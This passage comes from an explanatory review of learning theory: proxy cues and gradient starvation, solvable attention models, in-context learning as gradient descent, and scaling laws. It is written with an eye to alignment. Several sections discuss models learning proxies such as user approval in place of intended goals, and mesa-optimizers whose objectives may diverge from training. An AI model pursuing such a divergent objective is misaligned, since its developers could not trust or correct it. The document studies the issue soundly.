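where fᵢ is the neuron's contribution to the output and r is the error that the active neurons leave. The first neuron to grow to a size of about 1 becomes active, the active neurons together reduce the loss as far as they can, and the procedure repeats with the new r.

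They proved that this matches gradient flow for networks like the one in the table, in the limit of tiny initial weights. They also applied it to addition on a clock face with 20 positions, with the numbers encoded as a mixture of three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that each group of neurons specialises in one wave and that the strongest waves are learned first, and the trained network did this. They estimate that the wait before a wave is learned scales as the inverse cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes the wait roughly eight times longer if nothing else changes.

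The procedure covers only two-layer networks, and loss curves in practice are often smooth. Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small steps, which would reconcile it with the theory but make the individual steps hard to observe. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) provides some evidence from language, reporting that transformers learn relations among a few words before relations among many.

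### Blocked, or only late?

If the active neurons already fit every training example, r is zero and so is the utility of every dormant neuron. A proxy cue that never fails in training can therefore stop the network from ever learning the intended one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and demonstrated it with pictures of cats and dogs, altered so that light intensity revealed the class. A test on unaltered pictures showed that the network had not learned to use the whiskers and outlines, though they were still present in the altered ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons on points that differed along two directions. When the points were shifted slightly so that one direction was sufficient, the network ignored the other.

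The outcome changes if the cushion points to the wrong animal in a few training pictures. Suppose this happens in one picture in a hundred, and the difference-of-squares network starts from nearly zero. The network still learns the cushion first, but the cushion now leaves some error. The correlation between each weak cue and that error is about 0.04, compared with 1 at the start, so the weak cues grow slowly and take off about 25 times later than the cushion did. The network then reaches zero loss with a weight of 1/5 on each weak cue and none on the cushion, which is the intended solution. With one exception in a thousand, the weak cues take off about 250 times later than the cushion.

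In this model, an early proxy permanently blocks the intended concept only if the proxy is perfect. Otherwise it delays the concept for a time inversely proportional to the share of exceptions. A modern network, unlike the six-cue classifier, has enough capacity that it could instead memorise each exception by its incidental details and keep using the cushion as its cue for everything else.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating learning as data compression. A complex feature takes more bits to describe than a shortcut, so it improves compression only if it saves more than those extra bits when encoding the data. The paper predicts that learners move from shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, and neural networks followed the predicted path on a partly synthetic benchmark. The argument also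 implies that more data does not help if the shortcut never fails.

The choice of optimizer can reverse the order. Muon, which engineers have recently adopted for its speed, adjusts each update so that all its modes have equal size. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version on deep linear networks. All modes grow at the same speed, and a mode of strength s finishes after a time proportional to √s, so the weaker modes finish first.

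They then trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, adding to each picture one bright pixel whose position indicated the digit. To see which cue a network used, they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. The network trained with ordinary gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for much longer than the one trained with Muon. At the end of training it still followed the shape more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Learning strong features first helps when the intended feature is the strong one, but when the pixel was bright enough, gradient descent learned the pixel first and Muon did better.

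Learning some features early can also make later ones easier to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, define a target's leap as the largest number of new relevant inputs a network has to find at once. If the inputs are d random signs, a network learning the product x₁x₂x₃ alone has to find all three relevant inputs together, so the leap is 3. If the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the network can find them one at a time, so the leap is 1. They conjecture that training time grows roughly as d to the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is smaller than 2, and prove a version of this for some functions. With 100 inputs, adding the two simpler terms would make learning about a hundred times faster.

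### What the order says about objectives

The result about exceptions is the most useful one for alignment. If developers can name a proxy in advance, such as an answer's length standing in for its quality, they can check how often it fails in the training data and add cases where it does. The theory gives reason to expect that the number of such cases matters a great deal, and that a model might need much more training after it seems to have finished learning.

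Identifying the proxy is the hard part, because the calculations need a list of cues and their strengths, and in a language model both depend on features that the model forms during training. Nobody knows the singular value of "what the user actually wants" compared with that of "what the user will approve of". There is also no general rule that the simpler concept is learned first, because the same six cues gave −1 in one architecture and +1/9 in another.

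These theories come closest to modelling an objective with a network that has to find one solution and reuse it. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) studied linear networks with gates that switch connections on and off for each input. The gates let the network compute functions that no linear network can. On exclusive-or, a standard test of this ability, the gated network's learning curve closely matched that of an ordinary ReLU network. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) builds on this approach to analyse ReLU networks.

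In the main experiment, a network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, and the task was the same for all 49 routes from an input to an output. Training covered four outputs for each input, or 28 routes. Every route passed through a shared middle layer, while each input layer served only four of the trained routes. The middle layer therefore received more gradient and learned faster, and its weights grew larger by a factor of √7. The network learned to represent the same item in the same way whichever input it came from, and it got all 21 untrained routes right.

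Gradient descent's preference for this shared representation is interesting because a system that could reach one goal by many routes would need something like it. But changing the optimiser can remove the preference. In a version of the task with only 14 trained routes, Dragutinović and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent again generalised to the rest, while simplified Muon memorised the trained routes and failed on the others, although both reached equally low training loss.

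Even the successful network has no goal of its own. The experimenters set its gates by hand, so they decide which route each input takes. An agent with its own goal would choose the route because of the outcome it leads to, and none of these equations has a term for that choice.

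## Solvable models of attention and in-context learning

The attention layers in a transformer compute from the input which parts of it to combine, so no gates need to be set by hand. This helps transformers do in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

Simon and colleagues compare solvable models of learning to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly. The solvable case for attention is a single layer.

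### One layer, simplified

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers x. An attention layer multiplies each token by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The sum of products between token i's query and token j's key gives a score. A function called softmax turns token i's scores into positive weights aᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and the layer then updates the token:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ valueⱼ

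Layers usually contain several heads, each doing this with its own matrices.

Most solvable models drop the softmax and use the raw attention scores, divided by the number of tokens. This is called linear attention, although the output is still nonlinear in the input because the model multiplies tokens together. Theorists also assume Gaussian tokens, and often let the number of dimensions and the amount of data grow in fixed proportion.

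The standard task is regression. Each prompt contains N examples that follow a rule yₙ = w·xₙ, and then a query x_q whose answer the layer has to predict. Every prompt can have a different w. Without the weights that cannot help, a linear attention layer predicts

ŷ = βᵀ Γ x_q, with β = (1/N) Σ yₙxₙ

Here Γ combines the trained weights, and β measures how each input correlates with the answers in the prompt. In a long prompt, β is close to Λw, where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. A layer with Γ = Λ⁻¹ therefore gives nearly the right answer for any rule w, including rules that did not appear in training.

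### Position or meaning

An attention layer can attend to a word because of its position or its meaning. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) works out which of the two best fits a given amount of data. The layer it studies keeps the softmax but uses a single weight vector, Q, for both queries and keys. Each input sentence has two tokens, and each token is a vector of d random numbers plus a fixed code p that marks its position. The target is another attention layer, with hidden weights Q*, that mixes the tokens partly by meaning and partly by position.

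They let d and the number of training sentences n go to infinity with the ratio α = n/d fixed. Two order parameters, θ (the overlap of Q with Q*) and m (the overlap of Q with p), then distinguish the solutions. The positional solution has θ = 0 and m > 0, and the semantic solution has θ > 0 and m = 0. Both are minima of the training loss. As α rises past a critical value, the solution with the lower loss switches abruptly from positional to semantic. The more the target depends on position, the more data the switch requires.

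Gradient descent in 1,000 dimensions matched the predicted overlaps and errors. However, Cui and colleagues started each run close to the minimum they wanted to reach, and for the semantic minimum they started from the hidden weights themselves. From random weights, training could reach either minimum or get stuck in a third. The theory therefore predicts which mechanism fits the data best, but not which one training produces. They tested the transition only on this one-layer model, so the theory can't yet be used to predict a critical amount of data for a real transformer.

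Position here resembles an imperfect proxy cue. It leaves some error, which is why more data eventually favours the semantic mechanism.

### Memorising tasks or solving new ones

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, asked how many different tasks a layer must see before it can solve new ones. They drew k rules at random and built every pretraining prompt from one of these. Their theory has three main ratios, which they hold fixed as the number of dimensions d goes to infinity:

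- α = N/d, the length of the prompts
- κ = k/d, the diversity of the tasks
- τ = n/d², the number of pretraining prompts per trainable weight

They then compared the error on new rules with the error on the k training rules. For very long prompts and plentiful pretraining data, the gap between the two is

(1 − κ)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if κ < 1, and 0 if κ > 1

where ρ is the variance of the noise in the answers and c = τ/α. The factor 1 − κ has a simple explanation. With fewer rules than dimensions, the training rules span only a fraction κ of the space. Pretraining gives the layer no information about the remaining directions, which contain a fraction 1 − κ of a typical new rule.

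For example, a layer trained on 50 rules in 100 dimensions can be almost perfect on those rules, but its squared error on a new rule is about half the variance of the answers. A test that reused the training rules would not detect this error.

Encouragingly, the threshold grows only in proportion to d. Lu and colleagues compared the layer with an ideal memoriser, which assumes that every prompt follows one of the training rules and weights each rule by how well it fits the examples. The memoriser would need a number of training rules exponential in d to do well on new rules. For prompts of finite length, the layer's gap instead shrinks as 1/κ once κ is large.

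More pretraining data can also make the layer temporarily worse. With long prompts, many rules and a noise variance of 0.01, the theory gives an error of 0.52 when the number of prompts is 0.5d². The error then falls, rises to about 1 at 0.99d², and drops to 0.02 at 2d². Near d², the layer has just enough weights to fit the noise in every prompt exactly, which forces some weights to extreme values. A penalty on large weights reduces the peak.

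Lu and colleagues tested these predictions on small softmax transformers trained on the same kind of regression. In a model with two blocks of attention and ordinary neurons, the gap fell towards zero near κ = 1, somewhat earlier than in the linear theory. Across four architectures, the amount of data at the peak grew as a power of d, with exponents between 1.66 and 2.13, compared with the theoretical value of 2. Lu and colleagues doubt that the peak would appear in language models, which rarely see the same text twice.

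The analogous question for safety training is how many kinds of situation a model must see before it learns a general rule instead of a separate response for each kind. The theory suggests counting the independent ways in which situations vary, but nobody knows that number for a property such as honesty. Real tasks also resemble one another more than random rules do. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* analyses tasks with shared structure and again finds a sharp transition that depends on that structure.

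### One drop or several

Lu and colleagues calculate the result of training. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies how the weights change during training, and compares two ways of writing the same layer. Theorists often merge each head's key and query matrices into a single matrix U, so that Γ is a sum of terms vU with one value weight v per head. Real transformers train keys and queries separately. In the simplest case, each head then contributes v k qᵀ to Γ, where k and q are single lists of weights. Given enough heads, both versions can compute the same functions.

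The merged version is equivalent to a deep linear network with two layers of weights and one output. Such a network has only one mode to learn, so the loss drops only once.

In the separate version, each head can hold only one direction of the input. The layer learns these directions one at a time, starting with the one that varies most, and moves from saddle to saddle as deep linear networks do. For long prompts, the value weight of the head learning a direction of variance λ approximately follows

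τ dv/dt = λ²v²(1 − λv³)

where τ now sets the unit of time. This single number describes the whole layer during each drop. From a small start v₀, the wait before the drop is about τ/(λ²v₀), so a direction with a quarter of the variance takes about 16 times as long.

In one test, the inputs had four directions with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each prompt had 31 examples. The theory predicts plateaus at losses of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 and a final loss of 0.14, and six simulated runs closely matched these predictions. When Zhang and colleagues restored the softmax, the loss still dropped once in the merged version and several times in the separate version. These models were single layers trained on synthetic regression, so they are simpler than language models.

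The order of learning affects what the layer does with a proxy cue. Suppose that in pretraining the six cues vary independently, with variance 1 for each weak cue and 4 for the cushion. The prompt then contains the usual cats and dogs, so β = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2). After the first drop, the layer uses only the cushion direction. For a cat off its cushion it gives 2 × (−2)/4 = −1, which means a dog. Once it has learned all six directions, it gives 5 − 4/4 = +4. (The number overshoots 1 because in this prompt the cues all agree, unlike in pretraining, but the sign is right.)

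The result also depends on the pretraining data. If the cushion's variance in pretraining had been only 0.5, the fully trained layer would give 5 − 4/0.5 = −3 and classify the cat as a dog. Dividing by the variance gives more weight to inputs that varied little in pretraining. The theory can thus predict how a layer resolves a conflict between cues that appears only in the prompt, provided we know the cues and their variances.

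Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited pretraining data, so both versions end up learning the same function. With limited data, they may learn different functions. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) reports that, with fewer than about d² prompts, separate weights led to lower errors on new prompts by the end of training, although the training curves looked similar.

*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) varied the learning rate of the query and key weights relative to that of the value and output weights. Faster query and key learning concentrated attention more sharply on the relevant tokens but left predictive performance much the same, so a loss curve would show little of this difference in mechanism.

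*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) gives the most complete solution so far, but it also simplifies the most. It fixes the value weights and trains only the merged matrix. The prediction is then a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt, so training behaves as it does with a fixed kernel. The solution holds for a particular finite dataset as well as for averages. The paper also derives the final training and test errors when the training steps are noisy.

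Their solution shows that if there are fewer prompts than weights and no penalty on large weights, the layer keeps its random starting values along some directions, however long it trains. Two runs with different seeds can then fit every training prompt perfectly and still give different outputs on new ones.

*Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* tries to extend these results to nonlinear models. It tracks summary measures suggested by the linear theory, such as the effective number of directions in the weights, and uses them to explain why in-context learning appears suddenly in attention-only networks.

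### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

These theories describe what a layer learns during training, but a trained layer also learns something from each prompt. To see how, consider fitting a linear model to the examples in one prompt by reducing

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xₙ − yₙ)²

One step of gradient descent from w = 0, with learning rate η, gives w = (η/N) Σ yₙxₙ = ηβ. The prediction for the query is then ηβ·x_q, which is exactly the output of a linear attention layer with Γ equal to η times the identity matrix. The layer takes the inputs from the keys and the answers from the values, and computes the sum over examples in one pass.

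von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, pointed out this equivalence and checked whether training finds it. They trained one linear attention layer on random regression tasks with ten inputs and ten examples each. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. Matching predictions could have come from a different calculation, so they also compared the weights. After a correction for scale, the average of the trained weights and the hand-built ones performed as well as either. When they fed the layer larger or smaller inputs than in training, its errors grew in step with those of gradient descent.

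Deeper linear transformers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Their behaviour closely matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. When inputs have unequal variances, the single layer that Zhang and colleagues analysed also improves on a plain gradient step, because it uses Λ⁻¹ in place of a single learning rate. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies this kind of correction.

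The regression tasks in these experiments more or less forced the model to learn from its examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues instead trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences from simulated physical systems (*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, 2023). Here the inner loss measures how well a linear rule would have predicted each earlier item from the one before it. The theory requires each token to contain both the current item and the previous one. The trained models built these pairs themselves, since a linear readout could recover the previous item from the first layer's output at the current position.

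### How close this is to an objective

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimization for an optimiser that arises inside a trained model. They worried that its objective might differ from the training objective. The attention layer is the nearest case that can be solved theoretically. One can write down the quantity that the layer reduces, find the procedure in its weights, and derive both from the training data. The procedure also works on rules that were absent from training, so it is more than a stored list of answers.

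The layer is still far from a system with an objective of its own, because its inner loss is the training loss applied to the examples in the prompt instead of to the query. When the examples and the query follow the same rule, reducing the loss on one also reduces the loss on the other.

The prompt also determines what the layer fits. If the prompt's labels follow the cushion, the layer fits the cushion, and in the next prompt it fits something else. The weights store a learning procedure rather than an objective in the alignment sense, which would persist from one prompt to the next.

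The layer also does not check whether its step has worked. If it has learned the right step size for long prompts and someone then doubles all the inputs, along with the answers they produce, its estimate of w will be four times too large. The inner loss will then be nine times what it would have been with w = 0, so the "optimiser" has made its own loss worse and cannot respond. It cannot switch to another method because it has no model of what its outputs lead to and no way to compare alternatives.

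None of these models contains a learned inner loss that agrees with the training loss throughout training but can differ from it later. A solvable model would need one to be closer to the original worry.

### The same mechanism in language models?

It remains unclear whether large language models learn from prompts in this way. Dai and colleagues argued in 2023 that GPT models implicitly perform gradient descent on the examples in their prompts. Another paper asked in its title whether pretrained transformers really do this, and *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) revisits the question.

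Some evidence from small models makes the idea plausible. Training on next-token prediction, as language models do, was enough to produce the mechanism on the simulated sequences. Softmax attention does not rule it out either, since trained softmax attention with several heads performs almost like a corrected version of one gradient step, according to *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025).

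A related mechanism is the induction head, a two-layer circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Olsson and colleagues identified this circuit in small language models and found signs of it in larger ones. When von Oswald and Niklasson's team gave a two-layer transformer inputs and answers as separate tokens, its first layer learned a similar copying step that joined each input to its answer. Just afterwards, the model's error fell to the level of one step of gradient descent.

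Other results count against gradient descent as a general account of in-context learning. In the same team's experiments, transformers with softmax attention matched gradient descent less closely than those with linear attention. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a faster method that also accounts for the curvature of the loss. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns the gradient step if its training data meet a certain condition, and generally learns something else if they don't. Lu and colleagues see no consensus on which algorithm full transformers use, even for linear regression.

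Outputs alone are unlikely to show whether a model is performing gradient descent or simply comparing the query with past examples, because both descriptions give the same formula. The prediction after one gradient step is (η/N) Σ yₙ(xₙ·x_q), a sum of the example answers weighted by how similar each example is to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues were also able to build the weights by hand and compare them with the trained ones, but doing this for a language model would require knowing in advance what its weights should look like.

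## Theories of scaling laws and what a loss curve leaves out

Engineers can forecast a language model's loss fairly accurately before they train it, though nobody can yet work out what its weights should look like. They make these forecasts with scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss falls with model size, data or compute.

A language model's loss is an average over tokens. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, that token contributes −ln p, in units called nats. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that this average falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, in the number of training tokens D, and in the compute used. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues combined the first two:

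L(N, D) = E + A N^(−α) + B D^(−δ)

Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss, E, would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The fit gave α ≈ 0.34 and δ ≈ 0.28. With that δ, doubling the data shrinks the data term by 18 per cent, and halving that term takes about 12 times as much data.

These exponents came from fitting curves to training runs. Simon and colleagues group scaling laws with Kepler's and Boyle's laws as simple regularities found by measurement. A theory should explain where the exponents come from and, ideally, predict them.

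### Four ways to get a power law

The simplest derivation uses a fixed kernel. Split the target function into the kernel's eigenvectors, or patterns, starting with the largest eigenvalue. Suppose that pattern k has eigenvalue k^(−b) and accounts for k^(−(1+a)) of the initial squared error. With D examples, kernel regression learns roughly the first D patterns, so the remaining error is

Σ_{k>D} k^(−(1+a)) ≈ ∫_D^∞ k^(−(1+a)) dk = D^(−a)/a

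The exponent for data is therefore a. A model limited to N features captures about N patterns, so the exponent for model size is also a. Both results need a < 2b, because otherwise small errors in the early patterns dominate. The error in pattern k decays at a rate k^(−b), so by time t training has learned about the first t^(1/b) patterns, and the total error falls as t^(−a/b). For a given kernel and dataset, one can measure a and b before training starts.

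Another derivation starts from the dimension of the data. Natural images vary in fewer independent ways than they have pixels. If they vary in d ways, they lie on a d-dimensional surface, or manifold, and D examples on it are about D^(−1/d) apart. A network that draws straight lines between neighbouring examples makes an error proportional to the square of that distance. Its squared error then falls as D^(−4/d), so an exponent of 0.1 would mean d = 40. Sharma and Kaplan proposed this derivation in 2020. They estimated d from the activations of trained networks, so they hardly predicted the exponent in advance. Such estimates also become unreliable when d is large.

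Michaud and colleagues (2023) divide what a model learns into discrete skills, which they call quanta. The fraction of tokens that require skill k is proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and the model learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n skills, the remaining loss scales roughly as n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the exponent for model size is α. If the model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, it learns skill n once a dataset of D tokens contains enough examples of it. The number of examples scales as D n^(−(1+α)), so n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the exponent for data is α/(1+α).

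This gives a testable relation between the two exponents. If α is 0.34, the exponent for data should be 0.25, and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted 0.28. But *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024) refitted their data and got about 0.35 for α and 0.37 for the data exponent, which the relation predicts should be 0.26. The exponents are not yet measured precisely enough for a close match to be strong evidence for the theory.

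*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu et al., 2025) gives the fourth derivation. A model that describes each token with m numbers has to represent far more than m features, so it stores them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the interference between features falls as 1/m, largely regardless of how common each feature is. If depth increases in proportion to the width m, the parameter count N grows as m³, which gives an exponent of 1/3 for size. This is close to the measured 0.34, but the derivation uses no information about language.

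Without superposition, a model would keep only its m most common features, and their frequencies would matter again. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) analyse a different bottleneck, in which each word has a fixed random vector of limited width and the model predicts the next word from the current one. They derive the loss from the width, the vocabulary size and the power law of word frequencies. Experiments on two text datasets closely matched their curves.

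All four derivations produce power laws from different assumptions, so observing a power law is weak evidence for any of them. Power-law scaling may not require power laws in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) observed it in models trained on random walks on graphs, where the data had no explicit power-law structure. Huang and Deng describe the mechanism as still under investigation.

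### Feature learning changes the exponent

The kernel derivation assumes that the kernel stays fixed. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan worked out what happens when the kernel grows.

A rough version of the argument uses a linear network with two layers of weights. Its kernel grows in proportion to the length of the combined weight vector w that it has learned. In the notation above, the squared weight on pattern k is k^(b−a−1), so once the network has learned K patterns, the length of w is about K^((b−a)/2). If a < b, this length keeps growing and speeds up the learning of later patterns. Training reaches pattern K when

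K^(−b) × K^((b−a)/2) × t ≈ 1

which gives K ≈ t^(2/(a+b)). The error falls as t^(−2a/(a+b)), where the fixed kernel gave t^(−a/b).

With a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, the exponent rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 100 times as long instead of 1,000. Feature learning can at most double the exponent. If a > b, the length of w levels off, and feature learning improves only the constant in front of the power law. Bordelon and colleagues found the same division between hard and easy tasks in nonlinear networks. The exponent therefore depends on how a network trains as well as on its data.

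### An exponent predicted from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to predicting an exponent for language models. Its derivation uses two properties of the text and applies to models limited by data rather than by size or compute.

The correlation between two tokens weakens as they get further apart, and at a separation of n tokens its strength is about n^(−β). With D training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about D^(−1/2), which hides any weaker correlation. The model can therefore use context only up to a horizon of n* ≈ D^(1/(2β)) tokens.

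The other is how much more predictable the next token becomes with longer context. If the model uses n previous tokens perfectly, its loss exceeds the minimum by about n^(−γ). Substituting the horizon for n gives

L − L_min ≈ D^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models. These values predict an exponent of 0.185, so ten times as much data should remove about 35 per cent of the excess loss. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on different-sized subsets of these datasets. The predictions, which used no parameters fitted to the learning curves, matched the measured slopes within the error bars over most of the range they tested. When they rescaled the loss at each context length using the same β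 and γ, the separate curves collapsed onto one.

This result is impressive but not fully independent of training. Counting every possible context is infeasible, so they measured γ from the losses of trained models. Several architectures, including one that isn't a transformer, gave the same value. They also assume that a model quickly learns to use everything within its horizon, which they expect to be false for kernel methods and shallow networks. Toy data suggest that some other architecture might achieve a better exponent.

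The largest horizon in these experiments was a few tens of tokens. Current models train on trillions of tokens and can have contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory still holds at that scale.

### The loss curve bends

OpenAI gave theorists a harder case on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5 and proposed this loss as a measure for comparing developers. He calls it log-perplexity, which is the average next-token loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to the last of these, the typical probability given to the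 right token rose from roughly 37 to 47 per cent.

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written with Tom Cunningham for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

An ordinary scaling law predicts the opposite. Suppose that the training method stays the same, the loss is E + cC^(−s) for compute C, and compute grows by a factor g every year. Then the loss falls at the rate

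s × ln g × (L − E)

This rate shrinks as the loss approaches E. For it to become 7.1 times larger at the break, ln g would have to increase by the same factor, so compute that had been growing fourfold a year would have to start growing about 19,000-fold a year. Steady growth in compute therefore cannot explain the break.

One possible explanation, argued by the LessWrong user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from accumulated research and unused compute all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions three possible reasons to doubt the measurement: a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, a small test set, and Toby Ord's suggestion that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this last one.

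Scaling theories can help predict how a change of method affects the loss curve. If the new method leaves the exponent unchanged, it changes only the constant, which is equivalent to multiplying the data or compute by a fixed factor. The loss drops once and then resumes its old slope. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures share an exponent and differ in their constants, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that if exponents are fixed, researchers should now explain the coefficients.

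Other methods help more at larger scales. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines an innovation that has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If the gain follows a power law between those scales, the innovation raises the scaling law's compute exponent by about 11 per cent.

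OpenAI's plot cannot separate these cases because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka would like to see it with training compute instead. Even with that plot, we would need to know what changed before we could apply a theory. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues could accommodate a new mix of training text if β and γ were measured again, but it assumes that the test text comes from the same source as the training text, whereas OpenAI tests on its own code. None of these theories predicts when someone will find a better method or how large that method's constant will be. The break therefore doesn't refute them, but it does show that a law that assumes a fixed method is of little use for predicting the next few years.

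### One token in a million

Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Alignment is even harder to predict from the loss, because a behaviour can matter a great deal and barely affect it.

Suppose that on one token in a million, a model gives the right token only 1/148 of the probability it should. This costs ln 148 ≈ 5 nats each time. The average loss rises by

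5 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.000005 nats

An effect of 0.000005 nats on the average loss would be hard to measure. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that changing the random seed moved the loss of their language models by roughly 0.02 nats, 4,000 times as much. The test set would also need 160 billion tokens to estimate the average to within 0.000005 nats, if the loss on individual tokens varies by about 2 nats and the tokens are independent.

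Training has a similar difficulty, since the gradient of the average loss gives this behaviour a weight of one in a million. The model can still learn to handle it, because a trillion training tokens contain a million examples. But in the theory of Michaud and colleagues, each skill appears abruptly while the total loss falls smoothly, so the loss curve doesn't show when the model learns this one.

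### Equal loss, different models

Larger differences can also leave the pretraining loss unchanged. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures from the reply, including scores on an index of general capability:

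| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

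In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked for the same effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models. Base-model loss and release date together explained 90 per cent of the variation in their scores on a similar index. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight models were improving. The result was similar for loss on code, web text or other data. Ivanov also notes that a model could be arbitrarily capable yet have infinite perplexity because it never outputs the letter Z.

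The models in these comparisons differ in many ways besides their loss. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) comes closer to a controlled experiment. It used simplified datasets to train models that reached the same, statistically optimal pretraining loss but performed differently on later tasks. Training for longer after the loss had levelled off, using a larger model, or changing the training algorithm each produced such differences. The same can happen in fine-tuning, where the 100 copies of BERT had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test sentences but differed greatly in how much they relied on shared words.

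All of this evidence concerns capabilities and generalization. The experiments show that models with equal loss can behave differently, but none compared the models' objectives, so they don't show how much those objectives could differ.

### Predicting loss on chosen text

A defender of scaling theory could reply that the average is the wrong loss to predict. If the loss is averaged over only the one-in-a-million tokens, the bad behaviour raises it by the full 5 nats and is easy to see. Kernel theories already divide the loss by pattern, the model of Michaud and colleagues divides it by skill, and the work of Cagnetta and colleagues divides it by context length. In the cat example, the useful subset is pictures of cats off their cushion. All three solutions have zero training loss, but on these pictures the squared error is 0 for the classifier that uses only the weak cues, 0.79 for the lazy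 solution and 4 for the classifier that uses only the cushion.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that averaging losses over tokens hides useful information. They trained a neural network to predict a language model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard scaling curve. So finer-grained losses probably help to predict behaviour. But the predictor is a fitted network, not a theory. They needed a network because the tasks followed no common curve, with some improving steadily, some levelling off and some getting worse with scale.

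Developers first have to know what to look for, as they do when adding exceptions to the training data. If performance on the subset depends on a single skill that the model learns abruptly, extrapolating from smaller models may also fail just before the skill appears.

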